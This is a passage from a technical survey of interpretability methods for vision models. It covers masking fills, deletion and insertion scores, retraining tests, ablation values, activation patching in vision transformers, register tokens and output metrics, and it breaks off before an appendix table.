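| Method | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey squares | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
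| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

Covering random parts of the image with black or grey squares hurt performance more than covering the most important parts. This is probably because scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the most important parts tend to cluster. With layer masking, removing the most important parts hurt performance more, as expected.

The outline of a mask can also reveal the answer. A black shape cut exactly around a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi compared each object-shaped mask with a version cut into quarters, with each quarter moved to the opposite corner. This version covers as much of the image but loses the object's outline. ResNet-50 depended least on the outline with layer masking. The fill colour could also mislead the network, which often classified a prairie grouse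 as a black grouse when the masked area was painted black.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers also use masking to grade attribution maps, which give each pixel or image patch a score for its importance to a prediction. The standard tests come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. For the deletion score, the researcher removes pixels in order of claimed importance and tracks the probability p of the class that the model originally predicted. If t is the fraction removed so far, then

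deletion = ∫₀¹ p(t) dt

A good map makes the probability drop early, which gives a low deletion score. Suppose the probability is 0.9 until the decisive pixels are removed and 0.1 afterwards. A map that ranks those pixels in the first 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while one that leaves them until the last 10% scores 0.82. The insertion score instead starts from an empty or blurred image, adds pixels in the same order and measures the area under the rising probability curve, so higher is better.

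The insertion and deletion scores both depend on the fill. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that revealing an oval region on a plain canvas could make a classifier predict "balloon", so they chose a blurred canvas for insertion because it has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they chose a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. They described the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible. But a fill can fool a classifier just by looking strange, and the attribution map would then get a better deletion score because of the fill.

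The choice of fill can change which attribution method ranks highest. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. Their ranking by deletion score depended heavily on whether the fill was noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels or a partly filtered version of the image. The rankings were also unstable for vision transformers. Some attribution methods also need a blank reference image, and *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) found that its method scored best when that image matched the fill used in the test. A high score may therefore show only that the method and the test share an assumption.

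*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts close to the original photograph, while insertion starts from an artificial image. This is a good reason to trust the early part of the deletion curve, but by the end of the curve deletion has also produced an almost empty image. Sharply focused maps also tend to score better on deletion, and spread-out maps on insertion.

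### Retraining on masked images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the effect of the fill by training a model on images that contain it. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), applies an attribution method to every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If the new network does much worse, the removed pixels probably held information that it couldn't get from the remaining pixels.

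Their control experiment shows how much the fill can matter. When 90% of pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A ResNet-50 retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, and most of the original drop in accuracy came from the images being unfamiliar to the model. In the same retraining test, several common gradient methods were no better than random selection at finding important pixels.

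ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on three datasets, at five levels of removal with five repeats, which required training 1,350 networks. A more basic problem is that the retrained network isn't the one the researcher wanted to explain, and it may learn to use clues that the original ignored.

In an artificial example from Hooker and colleagues, only 4 of the 16 input features carried information about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly hurt a linear model that hadn't been retrained, but didn't hurt a retrained one. Hooker and colleagues took this as evidence for retraining. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, so the original model could use the 12 to cancel the noise in the other 4. The original model did rely on those 12 features, but ROAR didn't measure this because it tested whether a new model could manage without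 them.

Retraining also creates new clues, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR gives better results to blurry attribution maps. Blurring a finished map improved its ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the model. This is probably because blurry maps lead ROAR to remove solid blocks, which can't be filled in from neighbouring pixels. In a test on bird photographs, a retrained network had 71.0% accuracy after half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28.2% after one random rectangle of the same total area was removed.

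A transformer may not need retraining before it is tested with dropped tokens. Jain and colleagues found that ViT-S behaved almost the same before and after retraining with missing tokens.

### Choosing a value for an ablated activation

Ablation also needs a replacement value. It helps to write a head's output on image x as

a(x) = μ + d(x)

where μ is its average over many images and d(x) is what is specific to this one. Mean ablation removes only d(x). Zero ablation removes μ as well, even though μ says nothing about this particular image.

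Later layers were trained with μ present, so zero may be far from anything they normally receive. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head always passes on some mixture of information. Removing a large constant can also change how the normalisation step rescales everything else in the residual stream. Zero is often less unusual in convolutional networks. Many of them set negative activations to zero after each filter, so zero is common at any one location and usually means that the filter's pattern is absent. A whole map of zeros may still be unusual.

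For images, "the mean" can refer to several different averages:

| Replacement at a patch token | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The head's entire output | Nothing from this head |
| Average over images, separately for each position | What is specific to this image | What is typical of the position, such as an object in the centre |
| Average over images and positions | The image's content and the token's position | One constant vector |
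| Average over positions in the same image | Where things are | The image's overall content |
| Value from another image | This image's information | The other image's information |

Replacing an activation with the wrong average can make an ablation meaningless. Many convolutional networks average each channel over all locations just before the classifier. Replacing a channel in the last layer before this step with its own average over locations therefore leaves the class scores unchanged, however important the channel is. Averaging the channel over many images avoids this. In a ViT, the CLS token needs a separate average because its activations can differ greatly from those of patch tokens.

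A value from another image is realistic for the head on its own, but a head that supported "dog" may now support "cat". Li and Janson describe this as spoofing. They also found that most of the damage from zero ablation was artificial, but they measured this in a language model, and the proportion could be different in a ViT. Until someone measures it there, evidence that a component is important is more convincing if it holds under several replacement values.

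### When several parts carry the same information

Redundancy can hide importance in both kinds of experiment. If a model can recognise a zebra by stripes on either the neck or the flank, its answer changes only when both are masked. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, give this as a reason to avoid deletion. They instead copy each image patch's activations into a run on a blank image.

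Attention heads can back each other up in the same way, as they do in GPT-2 small. A small effect therefore means only that the model works without that component when the others are intact. Removing groups of components reveals more, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. The 144 heads of a Base-size ViT form 10,296 pairs.

### Dyslexify: switching off the heads that read text

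*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) ablates heads in OpenCLIP to protect it from typographic attacks. Masking the written word is enough to test whether it causes the mistake, but can't reveal which heads carry the word's meaning to the CLS token, which is what *Dyslexify* set out to find.

They first trained simple classifiers to identify the written word from the CLS token at each layer. Accuracy was low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, mainly after attention layers. To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's CLS-to-patch attention that fell on the text.

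They then tested the heads in order, starting with the highest share, by setting each head's contribution to the CLS token to zero. They kept a head switched off only if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. Because the previously chosen heads stayed off during each test, the search could detect some backup heads. It could still miss two heads that replace each other, because switching off either one alone would not improve accuracy.

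In the smallest model, the search chose 8 of 144 heads. Switching them off raised accuracy on images from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words in them from 46.9% to 66.8%, and accuracy on the ordinary photographs from 74.4% to 75.0%. Accuracy on a word-recognition test fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, as expected if these heads process text.

A second experiment makes it less likely that the result arose because zero is an unnatural value for these heads. The head with the highest text score in this model directed more of the CLS token's attention to the image when text was present, and more to the CLS token itself when text was absent. Hufe and colleagues forced the chosen heads towards each of these patterns. More attention to the CLS token weakened the attack, and more attention to the image strengthened it. This is a gentler test than deleting the heads' output because it adjusts something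 they already do.

They also compared the ablation with masking, in which a text detector found the words and a strong blur hid them. The table shows accuracy on the images with misleading words for two of the five model sizes.

| Intervention | ViT-B | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Heads switched off | 66.8% | 68.8% |
| Text blurred | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Both | 67.9% | 78.5% |

On this test, blurring the text protected every model better than switching off the heads did. The result of combining the two methods helps explain the gap of almost 11 points between them in ViT-G. Once the text was blurred, switching off the heads lowered the score by only about one point, so damage from the ablation itself can't explain much of the gap. More likely, some information about the text still reached the CLS token through other heads.

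The ablation also leaves the patch tokens unchanged. A model such as LLaVA, which passes patch tokens to a language model, may therefore still be able to read the word.

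## Choosing which patch tokens and layers to intervene on

*Dyslexify* changed only what reached the CLS token. To find out which parts of an image a model uses as evidence, a researcher has to choose which patch tokens to intervene on and in which layers. Positions are easier to choose in text, because two prompts can match word for word, while two images rarely match patch for patch. The content of a patch token also changes with depth. In the first layer it represents its own square of the image, and in later layers it carries information about the whole scene.

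### Matching positions between two images

Tokens at the same position in two photographs can cover unrelated things. If a dog is in a different place in each, copying the tokens from its position in the clean image can leave the patched run with tokens for parts of two dogs.

The patch grid also makes it hard to match tokens when an object moves or changes size. Suppose a model uses 16-pixel patches and an object measuring 32 by 32 pixels lines up with the grid, filling exactly four patches. If the object moves 8 pixels right and 8 pixels down, it touches nine patches: it fills one, covers half of each of four others and covers a quarter of each of the remaining four. Generally, no token over the object has the same content as before. Resizing the object has a similar effect. A move of exactly 16 pixels keeps the contents of each patch intact but shifts them to a neighbouring token with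 a different position embedding. The researcher could copy each activation to the new position, but the activation would carry traces of the old one.

Most experiments avoid this problem. Some use edited photographs or drawings that fit the grid, and some copy all the image tokens at once. Others, such as those using semantic image pairs, patch the question's tokens instead of the image's. A blank second image also works because it contains nothing to match.

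### From one token to the whole image

The researcher can copy anything from a single patch token to all of them. Each choice supports a different conclusion:

| Unit | What it means if copying changes the answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One patch token | The activation at this square is enough to move the answer | One token often has too little effect to measure |
| A token and its neighbours | This small area is enough | The resulting map is coarser |
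| All tokens that overlap an object | The activations at the object's location are enough | Tokens at the edge also contain background |
| All patch tokens | The information is still in the patch tokens | The result gives no location |
| The CLS token | The model has already gathered the information there | The result gives no location |

Intervening on more tokens or layers tends to have a larger effect simply because it replaces more of the network's activations. An effect from copying the activations at an object's patches is therefore more convincing if copying those at an equally large area of background has a much smaller effect.

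The third option requires an outline of the object. Joseph describes a set of ImageNet labels for which Rob Graham used the segmentation model SAM to outline every object in the scene. In a picture of a man eating a burrito, which ImageNet labels only as "burrito", these outlines can also separate the man, his shirt and the cutlery. The researcher must still convert each outline into a set of tokens. Including every token that touches the object adds some background, while a stricter rule can lose thin parts such as legs.

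Smaller image patches let researchers locate an effect more precisely, but halving the patch width gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many token pairs in attention.

Patch size can also change what the model learns. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared a ViT trained with 28-pixel patches to the usual 16-pixel version. For each photograph, they found the patch token most similar to the CLS token and checked whether it lay inside the box annotators had drawn around the object. It did in 44% of photographs with the 16-pixel patches and 52% with the 28-pixel patches, while classification accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Two models with different patch sizes may therefore differ in where they store information, not only in resolution.

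### Positions in a convolutional network

In a convolutional network, a position is a location in a feature map. Its value depends on a square of pixels called the receptive field, which grows with each layer. If neighbouring locations are j pixels apart and each has a receptive field r pixels wide, a layer with filters k locations wide increases the width to

r′ = r + (k − 1)j

If a layer moves its filters s locations at a time, the spacing between neighbouring locations, measured in image pixels, changes from j to j′ = sj. Starting from single pixels, three layers of 3-wide filters with s = 1 give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. In ResNet-50, the last map has only 7 by 7 locations for a 224-pixel image. Neighbouring locations are 32 pixels apart, but their receptive fields are over 400 pixels wide, wider than the image itself. A late location therefore has a clear centre in the image but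 no clear boundary.

Whether a shifted image's feature map aligns with the original's depends on the spacing between map locations, measured in image pixels. In ResNet-50's last map, this spacing is 32 pixels, so shifting the image by 32 pixels moves the pattern by one location, apart from effects at the edges. After a shift of 8 pixels, the pattern falls between locations. Small shifts are easier to match in early maps because their spacing is finer.

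Copying all channels at one location in a ResNet-50 feature map is the nearest equivalent to copying a patch token. Near the end of a standard ViT classifier, the patch tokens stop affecting the answer, but every location in ResNet-50's last map can still affect it because the network averages over them all.

### Where a counting model keeps the count

Huang and Chang's counting study shows that the best place to intervene changes with depth. Their 12-layer ViT learned to count up to ten objects in drawings, with 100% accuracy on test drawings. Each square filled one image patch, and each rectangle filled three.

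In the main pair, only the clean drawing had a rectangle beside the square. Huang and Chang ran six experiments, copying activations from each drawing to the other at the rectangle's position, the square's position or the CLS token. In each experiment, they measured the logit difference between the answers "2" and "1" after copying at each layer.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict the total count from a single token. A probe tests whether the information is present in a token, and patching tests whether later layers use it. The two methods often disagreed:

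| Depth | Copying object tokens | Probe on object tokens | Copying the CLS token | Probe on the CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Changes the answer at the rectangle's position | Low accuracy | No change | Low accuracy |
| Middle | Changes the answer even at the square, which is in both drawings | Rising accuracy, but still imprecise | No change | Above 90% |
| Final | No change | Above 90% | Changes the answer | Above 90% |

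Copying the CLS token in the middle layers or the object tokens in the final layers had no effect, although a researcher who used only probes would probably look for the count in those places.

Huang and Chang suggest that a count copied into the CLS token too early doesn't last because attention is still adding information to that token in the middle layers. They call this explanation preliminary. Object tokens can't affect the answer after the last attention step, but their lack of effect in the layers before it is an empirical finding.

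In drawings with more objects, the middle-layer tokens pushed the answer towards the clean count without containing the exact total. In one test, the clean drawing had a rectangle and three squares, and the corrupted one had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the clean run raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8, counting from zero. Also copying one square's token raised it to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but copying the tokens for the rectangle and any two squares never raised it to 4. Huang and Chang tested only one model, on 20 image pairs that all used one kind of drawing.

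### Copying a location into a blank image

Izadi and colleagues turned activation patching into an attribution method, Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP). It scores each location in a photograph as follows:

1. Run the model on the photograph and on a blank image, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Select the patch token at one location and its eight neighbours. Call this set S.
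3. Build a patched run that starts with the blank image's activations. In the first two-thirds of the layers, replace those in S with the photograph's.
4. Let the CLS token take in information from this mixture, layer by layer. After the last replaced layer, let the tokens in S continue through the network normally.
5. Read the score of the chosen class. This is the importance of the location.
6. Repeat for every location.

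If h_l is the set of activations at layer l and L is the number of layers, the replacement is

h_l(patched run)_S = h_l(photograph)_S, for l = 1, …, ⌈2L/3⌉

A 24-layer model therefore has 16 replaced layers. The patch tokens outside S keep their saved blank values throughout, so evidence from the photograph can't reach the classifier through them.

Doing this directly takes one run per location. To save time, Izadi and colleagues add a separate CLS token for each location and use an attention mask so that each token receives only its own mixture. This gives the same scores in two runs, one on the photograph and one with all the CLS tokens.

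The copied activations already contain context from the rest of the photograph. This helps when a patch, such as a piece of brown fur, means little by itself. But a location can also score highly because its token contains information from other parts of the photograph.

### How well CAAP works

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other attribution methods on ImageNet photographs. The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score. It also shows the pointing score, which is the percentage of photographs where the highest-scoring pixel falls on the object. Higher is better for both. DINOv2 is a successor to DINO, and DeiT3 is a ViT trained on class labels. All four models are the large, 24-layer versions.

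| Model | Insertion − deletion: CAAP | Best rival | Pointing: CAAP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 30.8 | 22.8 | 73.4 | 53.1 |
| CLIP | 41.5 | 31.0 | 74.2 | 56.3 |
| DINOv2 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 41.4 | 45.3 |
| DeiT3 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 82.8 | 70.3 |

CAAP lost to Libra IxG+, a gradient-based method, on DeiT3, mainly because its insertion score was 64.8 against 69.5. On DINOv2 it lost on pointing, though by less than the uncertainty of about 4 points in each score. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of especially difficult images, it lost to RISE's random masks, 20.3 to 23.1.

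Copying a single token gave the worst results, probably because one token provides too little evidence among so many blank ones. Using the 3-by-3 neighbourhood improved the insertion and deletion scores, and the map matched the object's outline better. The drawback is a smoother map, since the sets for two adjacent locations share six of their nine tokens.

In all four models, copying worked best when it ended in the middle of the network. Izadi and colleagues always started copying at the first layer and moved the endpoint one layer at a time. The deletion score was more sensitive to the endpoint than the insertion score was. Attention between tokens on the same object was strongest around the middle layers, after which these tokens attended more to the background. This supports stopping before the last layers, but the experiment didn't test each layer separately. Izadi and colleagues also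 used the same images to study these settings and to compare CAAP with other methods. This could favour CAAP, but probably only slightly, because a wide range of endpoints worked well.

White, black, average-coloured, noisy and blurred noisy blank images gave similar insertion and deletion scores, with modest differences in pointing. This is reassuring because the fill matters a lot in many masking experiments.

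A simpler method pastes the same 3-by-3 block of image patches into a blank image and runs the model normally. Comparing it with CAAP shows what copying activations adds:

| Model | Deletion: pixels | Deletion: CAAP | Insertion: pixels | Insertion: CAAP | Pointing: pixels | Pointing: CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 55.6 | 42.7 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 61.7 | 73.4 |
| CLIP | 43.9 | 34.4 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 59.4 | 74.2 |
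| DINOv2 | 49.8 | 43.1 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 52.3 | 41.4 |
| DeiT3 | 33.3 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 62.5 | 82.8 |

Copying activations mostly improved the deletion (lower is better) and pointing scores, and barely changed insertion scores except on ViT. On DINOv2, pasting pixels located the object better than copying activations did.

CAAP also works on convolutional networks, but it helps less. On four of them, its insertion-minus-deletion score was only 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than that of a method that removes the same area from the image.

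Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that the patched run combines activations unnaturally, because a few tokens come from a photograph and the rest from a blank image. They saw no harm to the model's performance, but advise researchers to keep the unnatural combination in mind when studying mechanisms. A high CAAP score shows that a location's activations can support a class in an otherwise empty context, but the model may use them differently in the full photograph.

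### Patch tokens that stop describing their own location

One possible reason CAAP points poorly on DINOv2 is that some of the model's patch tokens contain little information about their own part of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found these tokens by measuring the norm, or length, of each token's vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, usually in background areas where neighbouring patches looked alike.

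A linear probe could identify the position of 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the pixels in their own patch, but much better for classifying the whole image. Given only one patch token per image, a classifier for types of aircraft reached 17.1% accuracy with normal tokens and 79.1% with outliers. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to reuse redundant background tokens to store information about the whole image.

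Outliers can make patching results misleading. Copying a token from an empty patch of sky may change the model's answer, even though the sky provides no evidence for that answer. If the outliers are in different places in the two runs, copying at one position may add a storage token or overwrite one. Ablating the background may also remove information about the object.

Outliers probably don't fully explain CAAP's result on DINOv2, however. DeiT3 has them too, and CAAP had its best pointing score there.

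Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that the model can use for storage and that are left out of the final output. Registers raised the score of a method for finding objects without labels from 35.3% to 55.4% on DINOv2 in one test, but lowered it slightly on OpenCLIP.

### Moving the outliers without retraining

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that a few neurons in the MLPs determine where outliers appear. In a 12-layer OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the outlier positions just before the outliers formed. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else, the outlier moved to that position.

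Moving the outliers to an extra token outside the image also gave cleaner attention maps without retraining and left classification accuracy almost unchanged. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. The model therefore needs the outliers, but not at any particular place in the image. Moving them to an extra token before a spatial patching experiment would remove one source of misleading background effects.

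### Which models have outliers

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main findings on the largest DINOv2 model. Darcet and colleagues had linked outliers in DINOv2 to large models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in some small models, including the small DeiT3. The smallest DINOv2 model they tested had none. They also found that a token can receive a lot of attention without having a high norm, so a bright spot on an attention map isn't enough to identify an outlier.

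The role of outliers also depends on the architecture. In PVT, a transformer that reduces its grid in stages, a probe correctly identified the position of every outlier. Classification was slightly less accurate with outliers than with normal tokens.

These results cast doubt on a more recent claim by Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, that outliers mainly carry texture and background structure. They used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features and then removed the five most active ones. Removing features from outliers changed the model's later representations by 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers.

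The experiment used the small DINOv2 model, with outliers defined as the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms. This rule always selects some tokens, even in a model without real outliers. The comparison with registers is also hard to interpret, because removing the five least active register features had almost the same effect, at 47.05%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about outliers in larger models.

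### What registers leave unresolved

Registers clean up attention maps, but Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* found that the maps can still mislead. They restricted the CLS token in the last layer to attend only to patch tokens or only to registers. In the two smaller DINOv2 models, the patch tokens alone gave almost the normal result, but in the largest, the registers alone came closer to it than the patch tokens did. A clean attention map over the patches can therefore leave out the main source of the CLS token's information.

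Copying patch tokens in the last layers may miss information that has already moved to the registers. The image regions may still be important, since the registers must have collected their information from the image in earlier layers. An experiment on a model with registers should treat them as a separate unit, alongside the patch tokens and the CLS token.

Class information can also spread into the background when there are no high-norm outliers. Shi and colleagues found that the patch token most similar to the CLS token lay inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images for an ordinary ViT and 41.5% for a ViT with registers. For ResNet, using its averaged features in place of the CLS token, the figure was 68.4%. When they masked the half of the image patches most similar to the CLS token, accuracy didn't fall, so similarity to the CLS token is a poor guide to which patches a ViT relies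 on to classify an image.

### From an edited region to the final token

Vision-language models generate their answer from the final text token, so information from the image has further to travel. In October 2026, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced that information in three models that judged whether an image and a question were safe together. For example, the answer to "Can I cross now?" depends on the traffic signal in the image.

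They marked the edited region in each image pair and found all the visual tokens that overlapped it. They copied these tokens together from the safe run into the unsafe run, one decoder layer at a time, and did the same with the final token. They measured recovery as the probability of the answer "safe", rescaled so that 0 matches the unsafe run and 1 matches the safe run.

In early layers, copying the edited region gave substantial recovery, though usually less than 1. Recovery then fell towards zero, and copying the final token became effective later. The table shows the first layer, counting from zero, where copying the final token gave an average recovery above 0.5.

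| Model | Decoder layers | Image pairs used | First layer above 0.5 | Recovery one layer earlier | Recovery at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 25 | 44 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 15 | 18 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 25 | 26 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Changing one word of the question instead of the image gave almost the same layers: 45, 19 and 26. The late stage may therefore work similarly for evidence from images and from text, although the two sets of tests used different instructions and images.

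The pattern resembles the one in the counting study, where the effect moved from object tokens to the CLS token. But here there is a gap between the layers where the region mattered and those where the final token did. Copying the most relevant word in the question had little effect at any layer. The information may have been spread over several tokens, which would fit Salazar and colleagues' finding that the question's tokens can together carry an object's identity.

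The vision encoder mixes information across the image before the decoder's first layer, and most of the edited images also differed outside the marked region. Either could explain why copying that region alone didn't fully restore the safe answer.

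## Measuring the effect of an intervention without a token vocabulary

After changing an activation, the researcher has to measure how much the output changed. With a language model, researchers usually compare the scores of two words. An ImageNet classifier instead outputs scores for 1,000 classes, CLIP scores an image against captions the researcher writes, and DINO outputs only a vector. Whether an intervention looks important can depend on which measure the researcher chooses.

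### Four measures and a worked example

Let c be the correct class and w the chosen wrong class. P is the probability after softmax, and the subscripts cl, co and pt stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs. Zhang and Nanda define the common measures as follows:

- Probability restored = P_pt(c) − P_co(c)
- Logit difference: LD = logit(c) − logit(w), with an effect of LD_pt − LD_co
- Normalised logit difference = (LD_pt − LD_co) / (LD_cl − LD_co)
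- KL divergence restored = D_KL(P_cl ‖ P_co) − D_KL(P_cl ‖ P_pt), where D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) ln[P(k)/Q(k)], summed over all classes k

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that the logit difference equals ln[P(c)/P(w)], the log-odds between the two answers. The other classes cancel out of the ratio.

Suppose the clean image shows a cat and the corrupted one a dog:

| Run | Cat logit | Dog logit | Logit difference |
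|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Patched | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The normalised logit difference is (1 + 4)/(5 + 4) = 5/9, so the patch restored about 56% of the gap. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "cat" is 0.993 in the clean run, 0.018 in the corrupted run and 0.731 in the patched run, so the patch restored 73% of the gap in probability. The KL divergence from the clean run is 3.95 for the corrupted run and 0.28 for the patched run, so by this measure the patch restored 93%.

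Now add a third class, "rabbit", with a logit of 5 in the clean and corrupted runs and 11 in the patched run. The patched model answers "rabbit", but the logit difference between cat and dog is the same as before:

| Share of the gap restored | Cat and dog only | With rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 56% | 56% |
| Probability of "cat" | 73% | 10% |
| KL divergence | 93% | 46% |

### What each measure can miss

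The logit difference can also improve when a patch damages the model. If the damage makes the cat and dog logits equal, the difference is 0 and the normalised score is 4/9, or 44%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this because a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so almost any disruption will weaken that preference. They recommend checking the two answers separately. In the first example, the rise in the cat logit accounts for 3/9 of the restoration and the fall in the dog logit for 2/9.

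Probability can miss components that lower the right answer, because a probability that is already near zero in the corrupted run can't fall much further. Suppose a patch lowers the cat logit by 3 in the corrupted run. The normalised logit difference is −33%, but the probability of "cat" falls only from 0.018 to 0.001, which is less than 2% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in GPT-2 small, where two attention heads work against the correct name. The average probability of that name in the corrupted run was 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than that. One head lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as a detection, whereas logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads. With a stronger corruption, the starting probability was 0.0005 and the probability measure missed both. The same problem is likely in a 1,000-class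 image model when the corrupted image no longer contains the object.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities because each can show effects that the other doesn't. The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on factual recall, the total effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

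KL divergence covers the whole output and penalises changes in either direction. This helps when testing a circuit, because leaving out the components that work against the right answer can push the logit difference above the full model's and make the circuit look better than the model. But KL also counts changes the researcher doesn't care about, and it can become very large if the patched run gives almost no probability to a class that the clean run favoured. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) compares the class probabilities of different vision transformers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed ln 2.

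Some experiments count how often the answer changes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports this flip rate beside the normalised logit difference. A flip rate of 0.33 means the patch changed the answer in a third of the examples. Flip rates are easy to understand, but they treat a component that moves the model most of the way to a different answer the same as one that has no effect. If two components each restore 40% of the gap in the cat example, neither changes the answer alone, although both together would.

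Normalising gives unstable scores when the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly equal, because the formula divides by almost zero. In an extreme example from CLIP, Joseph and colleagues replaced the output of the last MLP with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the model's loss, the average of −ln P(c). The loss was 6.762 for the intact model, 6.768 with the output set to zero and 6.759 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction therefore "recovered" 136% of a gap of only 0.006. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) keeps values below 0 or above 1 unchanged, and checks that no example has a gap below 0.000001. That prevents division by zero, but an example with a gap of 0.01 would still pass and could dominate an average. It's safer to set a larger minimum gap, or to average the numerators and denominators separately before dividing.

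### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models keep a token vocabulary, so the formulas need little change. Golovanevsky and colleagues used both probability and logit difference on BLIP and LLaVA, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* normalises the logit difference as usual. Answers that take several tokens need an extra step. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* studies models that read numbers from bar charts, where the first token of "125" might also begin "12". It therefore sums the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it, and compares the two totals.

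### Supervised classifiers and the choice of wrong class

For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the 1,000 labels serve as a makeshift vocabulary, but they cover concepts unevenly. They include Pembroke and Cardigan corgis and three sizes of poodle, but no general "dog" class. A component that detects dogs of any kind can therefore be identified only by its effect on many breed labels at once.

The measured effect therefore depends on which wrong class is chosen. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logits of both corgi classes, Pembroke and Cardigan, and nothing to the logit of "revolver". For a photograph of a Pembroke, its effect on the logit difference is 0 if the wrong class is Cardigan and 3 if it is "revolver". Both results are correct, but the first covers only what distinguishes the two breeds, while the second also includes what makes the animal look like a dog.

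There are several reasonable ways to choose:

| Wrong class | What the logit difference measures | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The correct class of the corrupted image | The change from one object to the other | Needs a second object with its own label |
| The top class in the corrupted run | The move away from the model's new answer | The class can be arbitrary if the object was simply removed |
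| The runner-up on the clean image | The closest decision the model had to make | Often a near-duplicate, which hides shared features |
| All other classes together | The log-odds of the correct class against the rest | Near-duplicates count as errors |

The last option uses the log-odds of the class, ln[P(c)/(1 − P(c))], which takes the rabbit in the earlier example into account. To avoid penalising near-duplicates, the researcher can first add the probabilities of both corgis, or of all the dog breeds. The researcher has to make the same choice for every component tested on an image, or the scores won't be comparable.

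### Logit difference or KL divergence for finding circuits

Vi-CD searches for circuits in vision transformers by removing a connection if doing so changes the output little enough. Żukowska and colleagues measure this change with what they call the target logit difference because it gives a single number tied to the model's decision. They argue that comparing whole distributions suits classification less well, since most vision classifiers have no fixed token dictionary.

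That reason is not very convincing for ImageNet, where the list of classes is fixed and KL divergence is as well defined as in a language model. A better reason is that using KL would keep connections that only rearrange the probabilities of irrelevant classes. But this sensitivity to other classes could also be an advantage, because it would help detect when removing a connection raises the probability of a third class. The paper gives no formula for the target logit difference and doesn't specify a wrong class, so it's unclear which of the choices above this metric corresponds to, if any.

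An appendix compares the two criteria on a supervised ViT and on OpenCLIP. Żukowska and colleagues tried 15 thresholds for each combination:

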